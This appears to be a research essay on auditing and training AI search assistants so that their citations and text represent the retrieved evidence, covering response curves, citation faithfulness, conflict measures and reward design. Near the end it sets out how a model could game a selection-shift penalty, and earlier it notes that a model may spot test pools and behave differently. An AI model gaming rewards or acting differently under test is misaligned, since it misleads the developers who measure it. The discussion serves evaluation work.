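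Matching the pools is the difficult part. The auditor could rewrite each page to reach the opposite conclusion while keeping its style and length, but a rewritten study may contradict its own figures or information about it in the model's training data. Different real pages avoid this problem, although they will never match perfectly.

### Drawing a response curve

A response curve would extend the mirrored test from two mixes of evidence to many. The auditor would build pools of 20 pages, with the share of pages supporting "yes" rising from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, and keep the two sides equal in quality. The auditor would then plot the yes share of the citations against the yes share of the pool. The table gives the yes share of the citations for some possible patterns.

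| Pattern | Pool 10% yes | Pool 30% yes | Pool 50% yes | Pool 70% yes | Pool 90% yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Constant lean of 10 points towards yes | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Each yes page has twice the weight of a no page | 18% | 46% | 67% | 82% | 95% |
| Majority only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal space | about 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 50% |

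Proportional selection produces a diagonal line. A line a fixed distance above the diagonal shows a lean towards yes, but that distance can't stay fixed all the way, because the yes share of the citations can't exceed 100%. The third row, calculated for answers with one link, is more realistic. Its curve is furthest from the diagonal in the middle and returns to it at the ends, so an auditor who tested only very lopsided pools could miss most of the lean.

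If the line jumps at 50%, the assistant cites only the majority side. A flat line shows that the pool's mix makes no difference to the citations, and if it is flat at 50%, answers drawn from lopsided pools have false balance.

Like a pooled total, the average curve can hide one-sided individual answers. If the curves for different questions jump at different points, averaging them could also produce a smooth slope, so the auditor should plot each question separately.

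With 50 questions, nine mixes and five links per answer, the test would need only 450 answers. If the assistant picked pages at random, the average yes share at the 50% mix would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is precise enough to detect a 10-point lean. Real answers would probably vary more than random draws, though.

### Parts of the curve that researchers have measured

No published study appears to have plotted how citations change with the mix of retrieved evidence, but several have varied the mix and measured the answer's text. The closest precedent, *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), took films with mixed reviews and deleted between 10% and 100% of the positive or negative reviews. It then plotted how positive each model's summary was against the share of remaining reviews that were positive. Ideally, the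 line would have a slope of 1, but most models responded too little to small changes and swung between clearly positive and clearly negative summaries. Even for GPT-4, the correlation between the sentiment of the reviews and that of the summary fell from 0.90 with the original sets to 0.68 with the altered ones.

Those models are old, and deleting reviews changes the number of documents as well as their balance. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 210 questions about contested issues, adding accurate but one-sided documents to the search collection. As the added documents' share of the documents on each topic rose from 6.4% to 18.9%, the average stance of Claude Opus 4.8's answers moved steadily towards the side the added documents supported. On a scale from −1 to +1, it went from +0.12 to +0.37 when they supported one side and from −0.13 to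 −0.33 when they supported the other.

The added documents made up only 18.9% of the collection, but they could have made up much more of the top five search results, which were all that Claude read. Its large response therefore doesn't mean that it exaggerated its evidence. When Yang and colleagues replaced the five results with two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, the most extreme scores fell to +0.15 and +0.04. A response curve should use the mix of documents that reaches the model, not the mix in the collection it searches.

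Changing the mix of documents may have no effect on some questions because the model already favors one side. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave nine models arguments on 107 contested issues, either all on one side, three to one, or evenly split. Most models changed their position on many issues, but on some issues even entirely one-sided arguments had no effect. In 39% of the combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time when given no arguments. Auditors should record the model's answer without documents so that they can tell whether a lean in its citations matches that answer.

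A model's prior knowledge can also be a good reason to depart from the diagonal. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) gave GPT-4o three passages on questions it had answered correctly without help. With three Wikipedia passages that should have been correct, 38% of its answers were wrong. The error rate was 42% with one false passage, 46% with two and 57% with three. The false passages therefore explain only part of the errors, but a model that followed the majority less closely would have done better. A response curve is therefore most informative for questions on which informed people disagree and both sides have good evidence.

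### Problems with artificial pools

Documents in a pool affect one another, so two pools with the same share of yes documents can produce different citations. Wan, Wallace and Klein's *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) compared documents in pairs and found that relevance to the question mattered most. Naphade later tested groups of documents that all opposed a model's original answer. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 68% of cases when the documents were distinct and 77% when they paraphrased a single document. The other three models also changed their answers more often with paraphrases. Repetition generally had less effect when the model had already read one document from each side.

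An auditor who builds a pool in which 90% of the pages answer yes, but fills it with articles about the same study, might measure the effect of repetition instead of the effect of the mix. Each page should rest on different evidence where possible. The auditor should also draw several sets of pages for each mix, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually persuasive page.

A model might also recognise an artificial pool as a test and choose its citations more carefully than usual. For example, a pool that is 90% "no" pages would look odd after a search for "evidence that the policy destroys jobs". *CITECHOICE* reduced this risk by keeping the model's own searches and using ordinary instructions that did not mention a comparison. An auditor can also replay some unaltered records and check that the citations differ from those in the original answers by no more than the noise floor. This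 shows whether the replay changes the model's behaviour, but it can't rule out that the model notices the altered pools.

Replaying one model's search record with another model can cause further problems. When *CITECHOICE* gave GPT-5.4's records to Grok 4.3, only 45% of Grok's first answers followed the citation format. The estimated effect of structured text on whether Grok cited the target was 0.9 points based on the first answers, but 5.6 points after Grok was asked to correct the answers that hadn't followed the format. Ideally, each model should answer from its own searches.

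Replay also stops the model from searching again. An assistant whose first search returned mostly pages supporting a "no" answer might look for more pages supporting "yes" before answering, and auditors can't observe this by replaying a saved record.

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by deleting pages from real pools instead of building new ones. In the employment example, they can cut the 12 yes pages and 8 no pages down to ten-page pools with 2 to 10 yes pages, a yes share of 20% to 100%. The pools would be smaller, but they would look much more like ordinary search results because the assistant's own search returned every page for that question.

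## Whether the answer's text reflects the evidence as well as its links do

The comparisons so far have been between the pages a search retrieved and the pages an answer links to. But many users never open the links, so they see only the text, which can give a different impression of the evidence than the links do. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside a Google AI summary in only 1% of visits.

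In another version of the employment answer, the assistant cites three yes pages and two no pages, which matches the pool. But it argues only that the policy reduces employment, and it cites the two no pages just for the policy's start date and the number of workers covered. In a further version, the assistant cites five yes pages but explains that 8 of the 20 pages found no reduction and that the well-designed studies split evenly.

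The first version has a selection shift of zero, and every link supports its sentence, but the reader learns about only one side. The second describes the disagreement fairly, even though it has a shift of 40 percentage points. Its fault is that the sentences about the "no" pages have no links, so the reader can't check them.

An audit therefore has to count claims and positions as well as documents. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, and a position is an answer to the user's question that a claim may favour. Some claims, such as the date a policy began, favour no position, whichever page the assistant links to for them.

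### A link need not mean that the model used the page

A model can also write an answer from what it learned in training and then link to a page that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) called this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They pointed out that a correct citation is faithful only if the page also helped cause the model to write the statement. If a model states from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then links to a page that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful.

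Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to cite documents, on questions that each came with five Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase from the model's answer, added it to a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and had the model answer again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

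Command R+ is now an old model, and the researchers did not measure how often it would have cited the same passages without the added phrase. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) includes this control in a similar test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

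Adding words to an uncited passage moved the citation for 145 of 1,123 claims (13%) in three Wikipedia-based datasets, but for only 25 of 864 (3%) in a dataset of web text. The model always gave the same answer to the same input, so the added words caused these changes.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. Without the added words, 100% of these passages appeared among the answer's citations, because the researchers had chosen passages that the original answer cited. With the added words, 79% to 90% appeared, which could be mistaken for a large effect without the control. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim they had copied from, the rate was 11% to 20%. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such passages may therefore be too high.

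Both results also have a more innocent explanation. The altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. It fits the Batman case poorly, because the added fragment, "Heath Ledger plays the", includes neither a role nor a film.

The selection shift still measures which pages readers can see in the links, but it doesn't show that those pages shaped the answer. If the assistant would have answered yes from memory, giving it different pages might change its links without changing its text. An auditor can investigate whether the pages shaped the answer by removing documents and by recording the model's answer without any.

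### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation. They ran simple factual questions twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They then copied internal values from one run into the other. This showed which values changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence.

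The model relied heavily on matching names. If the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", an early part of the model processed the name "Uganda" and passed information to the same name in the question. Copying the internal values at that second "Uganda" from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both. Many other components contributed. Corrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring any single one typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

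The model's internal state at the answer was not among the most important influences on the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that this decision may happen in parallel with forming the answer instead of following from it. They did not trace how the model formed its answer, so this remains a hypothesis. The main experiment gave the model one document at a time, so it concerns whether the model cites, not which of 20 pages it chooses. Matching names would help little with that choice in the employment example, since all 20 pages presumably name the policy.

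Strengthening the identified components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on the simple questions. On 6,808 harder questions that required several documents, the same change raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

An auditor could instead ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document and answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?" It then had to reply "context" if its answer came from the document or "knowledge" if it came from memory.

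Before asking about the source, the researchers edited each model's cache, which stores internal values for text already processed. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache never changed the reply, although the models could quote the replacement document. Copying in the cache for the question and answer from a run where their wording was the same but the document was of a different type changed the reply every time. The replies therefore depended on a trace left while the models were answering, not on rereading the document.

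In the two smaller models, adjusting this trace during answering also changed whether the answer came from the document or from memory in 51% to 85% of cases. The trace therefore has some connection with the answer's source, but it might record that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. The researchers also kept only runs in which the original answer and reply were as expected, so their results don't show how accurate such replies usually are. In Naphade's removal test, a model usually named the wrong document, which is a reason not to rely on these replies.

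### Measuring how an answer treats disagreement

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, proposed two measures of how an answer handles conflicting documents. A language model splits the answer into claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The first measure, CS-C, is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The second, CS-R, averages the following ratio over the claims:

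contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so that an answer can improve its score by acknowledging both sides. The table applies the measures to some possible one-sentence answers from the employment pool.

| Answer | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|
| The policy reduces employment | 1 | 0.40 |
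| The policy does not reduce employment | 1 | 0.60 |
| Most studies find a reduction, but others do not (scored as one claim) | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence, split into two opposing claims | 1 | 0.50 |
| The policy began in 2019 | 0 | 0 |

The balanced sentence gets a perfect score when judged as one claim, because all 20 pages support part of it. If the judge splits it into "the policy reduces employment" and "the policy does not reduce employment", it scores worse than the one-sided yes answer. As the last row shows, an answer can also get a perfect score by leaving out the disputed question.

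The measures also give every document equal weight. In the earlier pool with one strong meta-analysis and 19 weak articles that disagree with it, an answer that follows the meta-analysis would have a CS-R of 0.95. An auditor could fix this by replacing the document counts with the declared quality weights.

The researchers first tested whether Gemini 3.5 Flash could detect conflicts in 2,293 sets of documents, and it was right 93% of the time. They then gave three models documents on 100 controversial questions and asked for three-paragraph reports. About half of the claims in the reports were supported by one document but conflicted with at least one other. Asking for balance barely helped. GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C fell from 0.513 to 0.504 with a brief instruction and to 0.502 with detailed rules, while Qwen3-32B scored worse with the detailed rules than with no instruction.

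Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed rules led models to write separate sentences such as "A reports X" and "B reports Y", which the measure penalises, so the small changes may understate how much the reports improved. Their results on factual accuracy are easier to interpret. When they told four models about the conflicts in their first answers and asked them to answer again, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points. It was also 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than when they only asked the models to consider the evidence carefully.

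### When a model picks one side without mentioning the other

Small models often fail to describe disagreement between documents, even when they are given only two and directly instructed to describe any disagreement. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen 0.8B pairs of documents with incompatible answers to the same question. When one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, the model just answered 1989. Across 1,500 answers, it mentioned the conflict in 35.3% and left it unresolved in 22.4%.

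The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal values that predicted almost perfectly which document an answer followed. About half of the answers originally followed the second document. Adjusting the pattern in one direction raised this share to 75%, and adjusting it in the other lowered it to 32%.

A different pattern, in a later layer, tracked whether the model would mention the conflict. The most effective adjustment made the model mention the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where it had ignored the instruction. Choosing a side and telling the user about the conflict therefore seem to be partly separate processes. The researchers confirmed the pattern for choosing a side in Gemma 3 1B, but tested adjustments to disclosure only in Qwen. Both models are far smaller than those behind consumer assistants.

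Larger models can also leave out a contradiction. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two conflicting sentences in collections of news articles. In one collection, the sentences gave different names for the original singer of an invented band. They tested 12 models in five languages. For each collection size, they asked each model 2,400 questions where the two sentences were in different languages. GPT-5.2 never gave both names when the collection had about 1,000 words, and did so only 13 times when it had about 25,000.

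The researchers told the models to answer with only the full name, which partly explains this result. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 cases (37%) with the short collections. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning settings, and they cite other work in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when asked to look for them. An assistant writing a longer answer would probably do better than the main test suggests, but GPT-5.2 still missed or left out most of the contradictions without the name-only instruction.

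The researchers swapped the languages of the two sentences and compared the answers to test whether language affected the choice. They estimate that language decided no more than about 10% of cases, but they appear to have divided the count for one pair of languages by the number of comparisons for all ten pairs. In the published counts for the longest collections, GPT-5.2 chose the same language both times in 649 of 1,200 comparisons (54%).

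A model choosing at random would also do this about half the time, but it would not consistently favour one language. GPT-5.2 chose English in 273 of the 302 such comparisons that included English. The language of the question mattered too. When the model chose the same language both times and Russian was one of the two options, it chose Russian 67% of the time for questions in Russian and 9% to 20% of the time for questions in other languages. An audit of a multilingual assistant should therefore ask each question in several languages, even when the retrieved pages stay the same.

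### Which of the cited pages the text draws on

An answer can cite pages on both sides but take nearly all of its content from one side. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly answers draw on their cited pages. They split answers to 1,100 queries per system into claims and divided each cited page into passages of about 100 words. A language model estimated how likely each passage was to support each claim. A page's coverage is the highest probability among its passages for each claim, averaged over all the claims. The "Equal Coverage" score is how far, on average, each page's coverage is from the mean for all the cited pages, so zero means the answer draws on them evenly.

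Suppose that, in the version of the employment answer with balanced links, the three yes pages each have a coverage of 0.8 and the two no pages each have 0.1. The mean coverage is 0.52, and the score is (3 × 0.28 + 2 × 0.42) / 5, or about 0.34. In the study, the average score was 0.164 for GPT-4o-mini with web search and 0.177 for Google's AI Overviews. That difference disappeared when the researchers compared only queries that both systems had answered.

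The score doesn't account for pages that the answer leaves out. If an answer cites five yes pages and draws on them equally, it scores zero, whichever side the other 15 pages support. An auditor with the search record can solve this by calculating coverage for all 20 pages and comparing the averages for the two sides.

Some kinds of pages contributed less to the answer's text than their citations suggested. In AI Overviews, the coverage of social media and forum pages was 22 percentage points below the average for the pages cited in the same answer, while Wikipedia's was 5 points above. Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, since a forum thread may contain only one useful sentence.

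Pages with fewer than 200 words also had low coverage, but largely because of the scoring method. A long page has more passages, so its best match is likely to be better. When the researchers averaged over all passages in a smaller sample, the shortfall for short pages shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1 in AI Overviews and disappeared for GPT-4o-mini. They did not have people check the support estimates.

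Huang and colleagues also found less hedging in answers that used a search. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without search and 1.5% with it, compared with 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews. AI Overviews uses a different company's model, so search may not explain the whole drop. The study compared answers with each other, not with their sources, and a model may hedge less after a search because it has found the answer.

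An auditor has to compare each claim in an answer with the passage it came from to find out whether the answer removes justified doubt. For example, changing a study's finding that a policy "may have reduced employment among teenagers" to "reduced employment" drops both the uncertainty and the limit to teenagers. The link would probably still pass a loose check of whether the study supports the claim.

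### Scoring each position's share of the text

To measure how much of the text favours each position, the auditor can split the answer into claims, keeping any qualification with the statement it qualifies. Raters who can't see the links then label each claim as favouring yes, favouring no, mixed or neither. A position's share is the number of words in claims that favour it, divided by the number of words in claims that favour either position. Half the words in a mixed claim can count towards each side.

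Suppose the version with balanced links has 200 words arguing for yes, none for no, and 50 words of background. The version with one-sided links has 120 words for yes and 80 for no.

| Version | Yes share of cited pages | Yes share of the text | Shift in the links | Shift in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced links, one-sided text | 60% | 100% | 0 points | +40 points |
| One-sided links, balanced text | 100% | 60% | +40 points | 0 points |

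The target for the text can be the same as for the links, including any declared weights. When a meta-analysis deserves more attention than a single link can show, its share of the text is the better measure, because most of an answer's words can be about one page.

Word counts don't measure how the answer treats a position. An answer could describe the studies that answer no in 80 words and then dismiss them, or discuss both sides equally and then conclude firmly that the policy reduces employment. Raters should also record the answer's overall conclusion, how confidently the answer states it, and whether the answer accepts, reports or rejects each position. They should score confidence separately because it can improve while balance does not. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that deep research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search, but most of their answers to debate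 questions were still one-sided.

Using a language model as the judge makes this practical but adds errors. Splitting claims badly can turn a balanced sentence into two one-sided ones, as in the *ConflictScore* example. The judge can also misread pages that present both sides. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of Gemini's apparent errors and found that 28 came from faulty or outdated labels in the test data, 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves, 6 were reasoning errors, and 5 were confusions over names.

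Small error rates add up when a judge checks every claim against every page. Suppose the judge mistakes a supporting page for a contradicting one 2% of the time, and its errors are independent. A claim that all 20 pages support would then appear in conflict 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰), compared with 10% for a pool of five pages. CS-C would therefore make assistants that retrieve more pages look worse. The average CS-R for such a claim would be 0.02 for either pool size, so CS-R is the safer measure for comparing assistants.

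Before trusting an automated judge, the auditor should have people label a sample of claims from each side and check whether the judge makes more mistakes on one side than the other. The auditor should also give it answers with a known balance, including the two versions of the employment answer in the table. If the judge scores those two versions alike, it can't distinguish a fair account from a one-sided one.

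## Whether representative selection can be trained

If an audit finds unrepresentative citations, the developer's simplest remedy is an instruction to the model, but the instructions that researchers have tested worked poorly unless they were very specific.

### Asking the model to be fair

Dai and colleagues tried two instructions in their experiment with pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning news articles. One told the model to keep its answer and citations "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes". The other told it to analyse each article's possible political bias first, then do the same. In nearly all cases, the models cited left-leaning articles even more often with these instructions than without them.

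The experiment doesn't show why. Neither instruction defined an unbiased choice between the two articles, so a model that rates left-leaning outlets as less biased could have followed the instruction by citing them more. These models are now old, but a general request for balance also made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-Mini in the *ConflictScore* tests.

Song and colleagues tested two instructions that addressed the models' assumption that a preferred retailer's missing price would be low, and found that the more specific one had a larger effect. Telling five models that a product's web address had no relation to its price changed how often they chose the preferred retailer's product by at most 1.3 percentage points. Telling them that the other retailer was usually cheap cut the rate by 7.4 to 22.5 points.

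Even then, four of the five models still chose the preferred retailer's product 74% to 83% of the time. The instruction that worked also contained a claim that might be false, and its writer had to know which retailer the model disfavoured. An equivalent for the employment question might be "university websites usually have the stronger studies", which would be wrong for some questions.

An instruction can instead tell the model what mix of opinions to aim for. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, tested prompts based on the mix in the source documents. The prompts made the summaries of three small models somewhat fairer, but an automated judge rated the summaries from two of them as clearly worse. For Gemma 2, the share of comparisons the original summary won exceeded the share it lost by 43 to 51 percentage points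 across ratings of fluency, relevance and factual accuracy.

### Creating and removing a preference

Training changes the model itself. One common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. It adjusts the model to increase this margin:

margin = β × [log(new / old probability of the better answer) − log(new / old probability of the worse answer)]

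The "old" probabilities come from the model before training, and β controls how far the trained model may move from it. The formula doesn't include why one answer is better, so the model can learn any feature that tends to accompany the better answers.

Song and colleagues showed that a publisher's name can become such a feature. They trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of products. The better product in each pair met more of the user's requirements, and the researchers controlled how often it had a particular seller's name. They then tested the models on pairs of equally good products. One version of the experiment used invented sellers, and another had Amazon compete with eBay, Etsy or AliExpress.

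| Training | How often models chose the invented seller | How often models chose Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| Seller has the better product in 50% of pairs | about 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| Seller has the better product in 80% of pairs | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Seller has the better product in 20% of pairs | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The same thing could happen with evidence. If human raters reward answers based on sound studies, and most of the sound studies in the training data come from famous journals, a model may learn to favour those journals' names even when another source is just as good. The Amazon result suggests fixing this by balancing the training pairs so that a journal's name no longer predicts the better answer.

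We can infer much less about stance from the experiment, because a page's conclusion is part of its text and can't be moved to another page the way a seller's name can be moved between products. To balance stance, a developer would need pairs in which the stronger study supports "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. Training on these pairs might teach a model not to treat a conclusion as a sign of quality. It wouldn't teach the model to represent a mix of evidence, because a model that always picks the stronger study could still cite five pages supporting "yes" if those were the five strongest. The test products also came from the same kind of shopping request as the training products, so it is unclear whether the change would carry over to other tasks.

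### What citation rewards measure now

Reinforcement learning can train a model on whole answers instead of single choices. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, used this method to train an open model with 8 billion parameters to write long research reports, and they published the formula for its citation reward:

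citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that are valid

A citation is valid if it points to a text extract that the model's tools returned. A language model judges whether the cited text supports each claim fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and whether that text is relevant (1 or 0). The claim score is the harmonic mean of these two scores, 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance). A claim without a citation scores 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.

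The table applies the formula to four possible answers to the employment question. All the citations are valid and relevant.

| Answer | Average claim score | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five yes claims, each fully supported | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus an uncited sentence saying that 8 of the 20 pages disagree | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| The same five, plus a claim about the opposing studies that its link only partly supports | 0.94 | 0.97 |
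| Three yes claims and two no claims, each fully supported | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The one-sided answer gets the same full reward as the answer whose links match the pool of retrieved pages. Acknowledging the disagreement lowers the reward unless the model also finds a page that fully supports the acknowledgement.

The citation reward only supplements DR Tulu's main reward, which comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model writes for each question after reading search results. For the employment question, one criterion might require the answer to mention studies that found no reduction. This criterion would reward coverage of both sides, but a single sentence could satisfy it, and the published method does not guarantee that the rubric would include it.

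Citation rewards can also fail to measure what they are meant to. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a reward before using it for training. In logged answers from a search model, they replaced a citation with a real passage that the model had never retrieved, leaving the answer and searches unchanged. A sound reward should always score the altered version lower.

The reward the researchers tested combined answer quality, support for the citations, search costs and several penalties. On 593 questions, it scored the altered version at least as high as the original in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 6.7% when they picked whichever of eight replacement passages scored best. The existing penalty for citing unretrieved passages was only about 0.08 points, while a replacement could gain up to 0.81 points elsewhere in the formula. Adding a penalty of 1.2 points eliminated the successful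 replacements.

Adding more penalties made the reward worse again. With the larger set of penalties, 3.4% of the altered answers still scored at least as high. In one case, a replacement gained 0.81 points and lost 1.2 for citing an unretrieved passage, but it also removed a citation that had a different penalty of 0.8 points, for a net gain of 0.41 points.

These results concern how the reward scores altered answers, and they don't show that models learn to cheat this way. In a training run with the 1.2-point penalty, only 18 of 58,368 answers cited a passage the model hadn't retrieved. Liu and colleagues also note that the penalty depends only on whether the model retrieved the passage, not on whether the passage supports the claim. A developer who adds a reward term for representativeness should test it the same way, for example by replacing the opposing citations in a balanced answer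 and checking that the score falls.

### Training summaries to reflect their sources

Researchers have already trained models to represent a mix of views in summaries. Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, used a reward close to a penalty on the selection shift:

polarity reward = −|polarity of the summary − polarity of the source documents|

For product reviews, polarity runs from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). After a small model was trained with this reward and two others, for preserving content and for fluency, the average polarity gap between its summaries and the reviews fell from 0.178 to 0.153. For human-written summaries, the gap was 0.141.

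Training on the polarity reward alone cut the gap to 0.125, smaller than the gap for the human summaries, but the resulting summaries shared less wording with the human ones. A model can therefore match the balance of its sources while getting worse at summarising them. The full training sometimes changed summaries very little. In one case, it added a single sentence about blisters to an entirely positive summary of hiking boot reviews, and human evaluators judged the result unbiased. That may be fair for a popular boot, but one sentence would not adequately represent 8 critical pages out of 20.

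Li and colleagues used DPO instead. Their method, FairPO, has a model summarise a set of documents and finds which group of documents the summary covers most and which it covers least. The model then writes two more summaries, one after FairPO removes a tenth of the documents from the set, all from the most covered group, and one after it removes the same number from the least covered group instead. The most even of the three summaries becomes the better answer in a training pair, and the least even becomes the worse one. FairPO also gives more weight to pairs that correct an imbalance in coverage across the whole collection.

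Across three models, FairPO reduced the average lean over many summaries by 62% to 73%, but the unevenness of individual summaries by only 12% to 21%. Much of the remaining unevenness presumably cancels out between summaries, which doesn't help someone who reads only one. Human annotators preferred the FairPO summary in 18 of 30 comparisons with ordinary DPO and the DPO summary in 9. Scores from an automated judge showed no general loss of quality.

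Other methods train for coverage of viewpoints. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a model mainly for the share of a set of human-written perspectives that its answer matches. In *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG*, Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026) left the answering model unchanged and trained a small program to decide which documents the model receives. At each step, the program adds the document it predicts will contribute the most viewpoints not found in the documents already chosen.

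The test used four collections in which each document's viewpoint was known. Within a fixed length limit, the program's selections covered an average of 95.9% of the viewpoints, compared with 85.7% for selecting the most relevant documents and 91.4% for selecting at random. Relevance ranking can therefore cover fewer viewpoints than random selection, probably because the most relevant documents tend to resemble one another. Two of the collections had only six test questions each, so the size of the program's advantage is uncertain. The program also aims to include each viewpoint at least once, so a selection with one page answering "no" and a dozen answering "yes" would meet its goal.

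These methods show that training can change how a model handles a mix of views, at least for short texts and small models. None of them trains an assistant to choose citations that represent its search results.

### How a model could game a penalty on selection shift

A developer could add the missing term directly:

reward = answer quality + citation reward − k × |selection shift|

In the employment example, if k is 1 and the shift is expressed as a fraction, an answer with five yes links loses 0.4 points, and an answer with three yes links and two no links loses nothing.

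This reward has problems even if the model doesn't exploit it. Suppose 60% of the retrieved pages say yes and the answer has one link. Citing a yes page gives a shift of 0.4, and citing a no page gives a shift of 0.6. The model therefore earns the most reward by always citing a yes page, although a proportional selector would cite a no page 40% of the time. Averaging the shift over many answers before taking its absolute value would fix this, but it would also let answers that are one-sided in opposite directions cancel out.

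The penalty may also have no effect if the model's answers are all equally unbalanced. Both DR Tulu and the *HERALD* training runs used GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If all eight answers in a group cite five yes pages, each loses 0.4 points and so does the average, so no answer's reward changes relative to the average. If one of the eight matches the pool, it gains 0.35 points relative to the average and the others lose 0.05. A developer may therefore need to train the model on examples of balanced answers first, so that some appear in each group.

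Once the penalty has an effect, a model could reduce it without representing the evidence better. The simplest way is to cite pages from the underrepresented side only for background facts, as the one-sided answer in the previous section did with two "no" pages. The developer could prevent this by counting a citation towards a side only if the sentence it supports presents that side's conclusion, and by also scoring each side's share of the text.

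A model could also learn to cite a fixed quota from each side. If most training pools are split about 60:40, always citing three pages from the larger side and two from the smaller earns nearly the full reward. The same habit would produce false balance when 18 good pages support one side and 2 support the other. Training pools should therefore range from very lopsided to even. A quota would appear as a flat line on the response curve described earlier.

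If the model writes its own queries, it can reduce the shift by changing the pool instead of the citations. A search for "evidence that the policy destroys jobs" might return 20 yes pages, and citing five of them would then produce no shift. Retrieving only five pages and citing all of them would also produce none. DR Tulu's reward for searching wouldn't prevent this, because it counts searches, up to three, and ignores what they return. Training on saved search records does prevent it, because the model can't alter the pool. The developer would then have to check separately that the model still searches widely when it writes its own queries.

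The labels may be the hardest part to protect. Suppose the judge labels 80% of pages correctly and so, as calculated earlier, measures the employment pool as 56% yes. It will mislabel about two of the 12 yes pages as no. If a model cites those two pages and three correctly labelled yes pages, all five citations are yes pages, but the judge measures a yes share of 60%. The measured shift is 4 points, while the true shift is 40. An auditor would rarely see an ordinary model choose this combination by chance, but training rewards the model whenever it does. The model could then learn to favour pages that the judge tends to mislabel, such as yes studies with heavily hedged summaries.

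### Whether representativeness should only be audited

These problems suggest a more cautious policy, which is for developers and outsiders to measure representativeness without training models on it. The argument for this is that there is no agreed target to train towards, the labels are too unreliable to serve as a reward, and a measure stops being informative once a model is trained on it.

The lack of an agreed target makes representative selection harder to train. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, since moderate views are also a position, and that even taking no position favours the stronger side. The five standards of representativeness also conflict, so a model trained on one may do badly on another.

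Audits need a target as much as training does. However, an auditor can report results under several standards and let readers decide which one matters. A single reward can't do this, which is a good reason to choose training cases carefully. Some selections fail nearly every standard. If a pool has ten yes pages and ten no pages of equal quality, citing five yes pages and nothing else is neither proportional nor equal, leaves out a position, and would give most readers the wrong impression. A developer could train only on cases like this and leave the disputed ones to audits. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) makes a similar point about neutrality, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that it can be a matter of degree. A model can therefore become less one-sided even if no one has settled what perfect balance would be.

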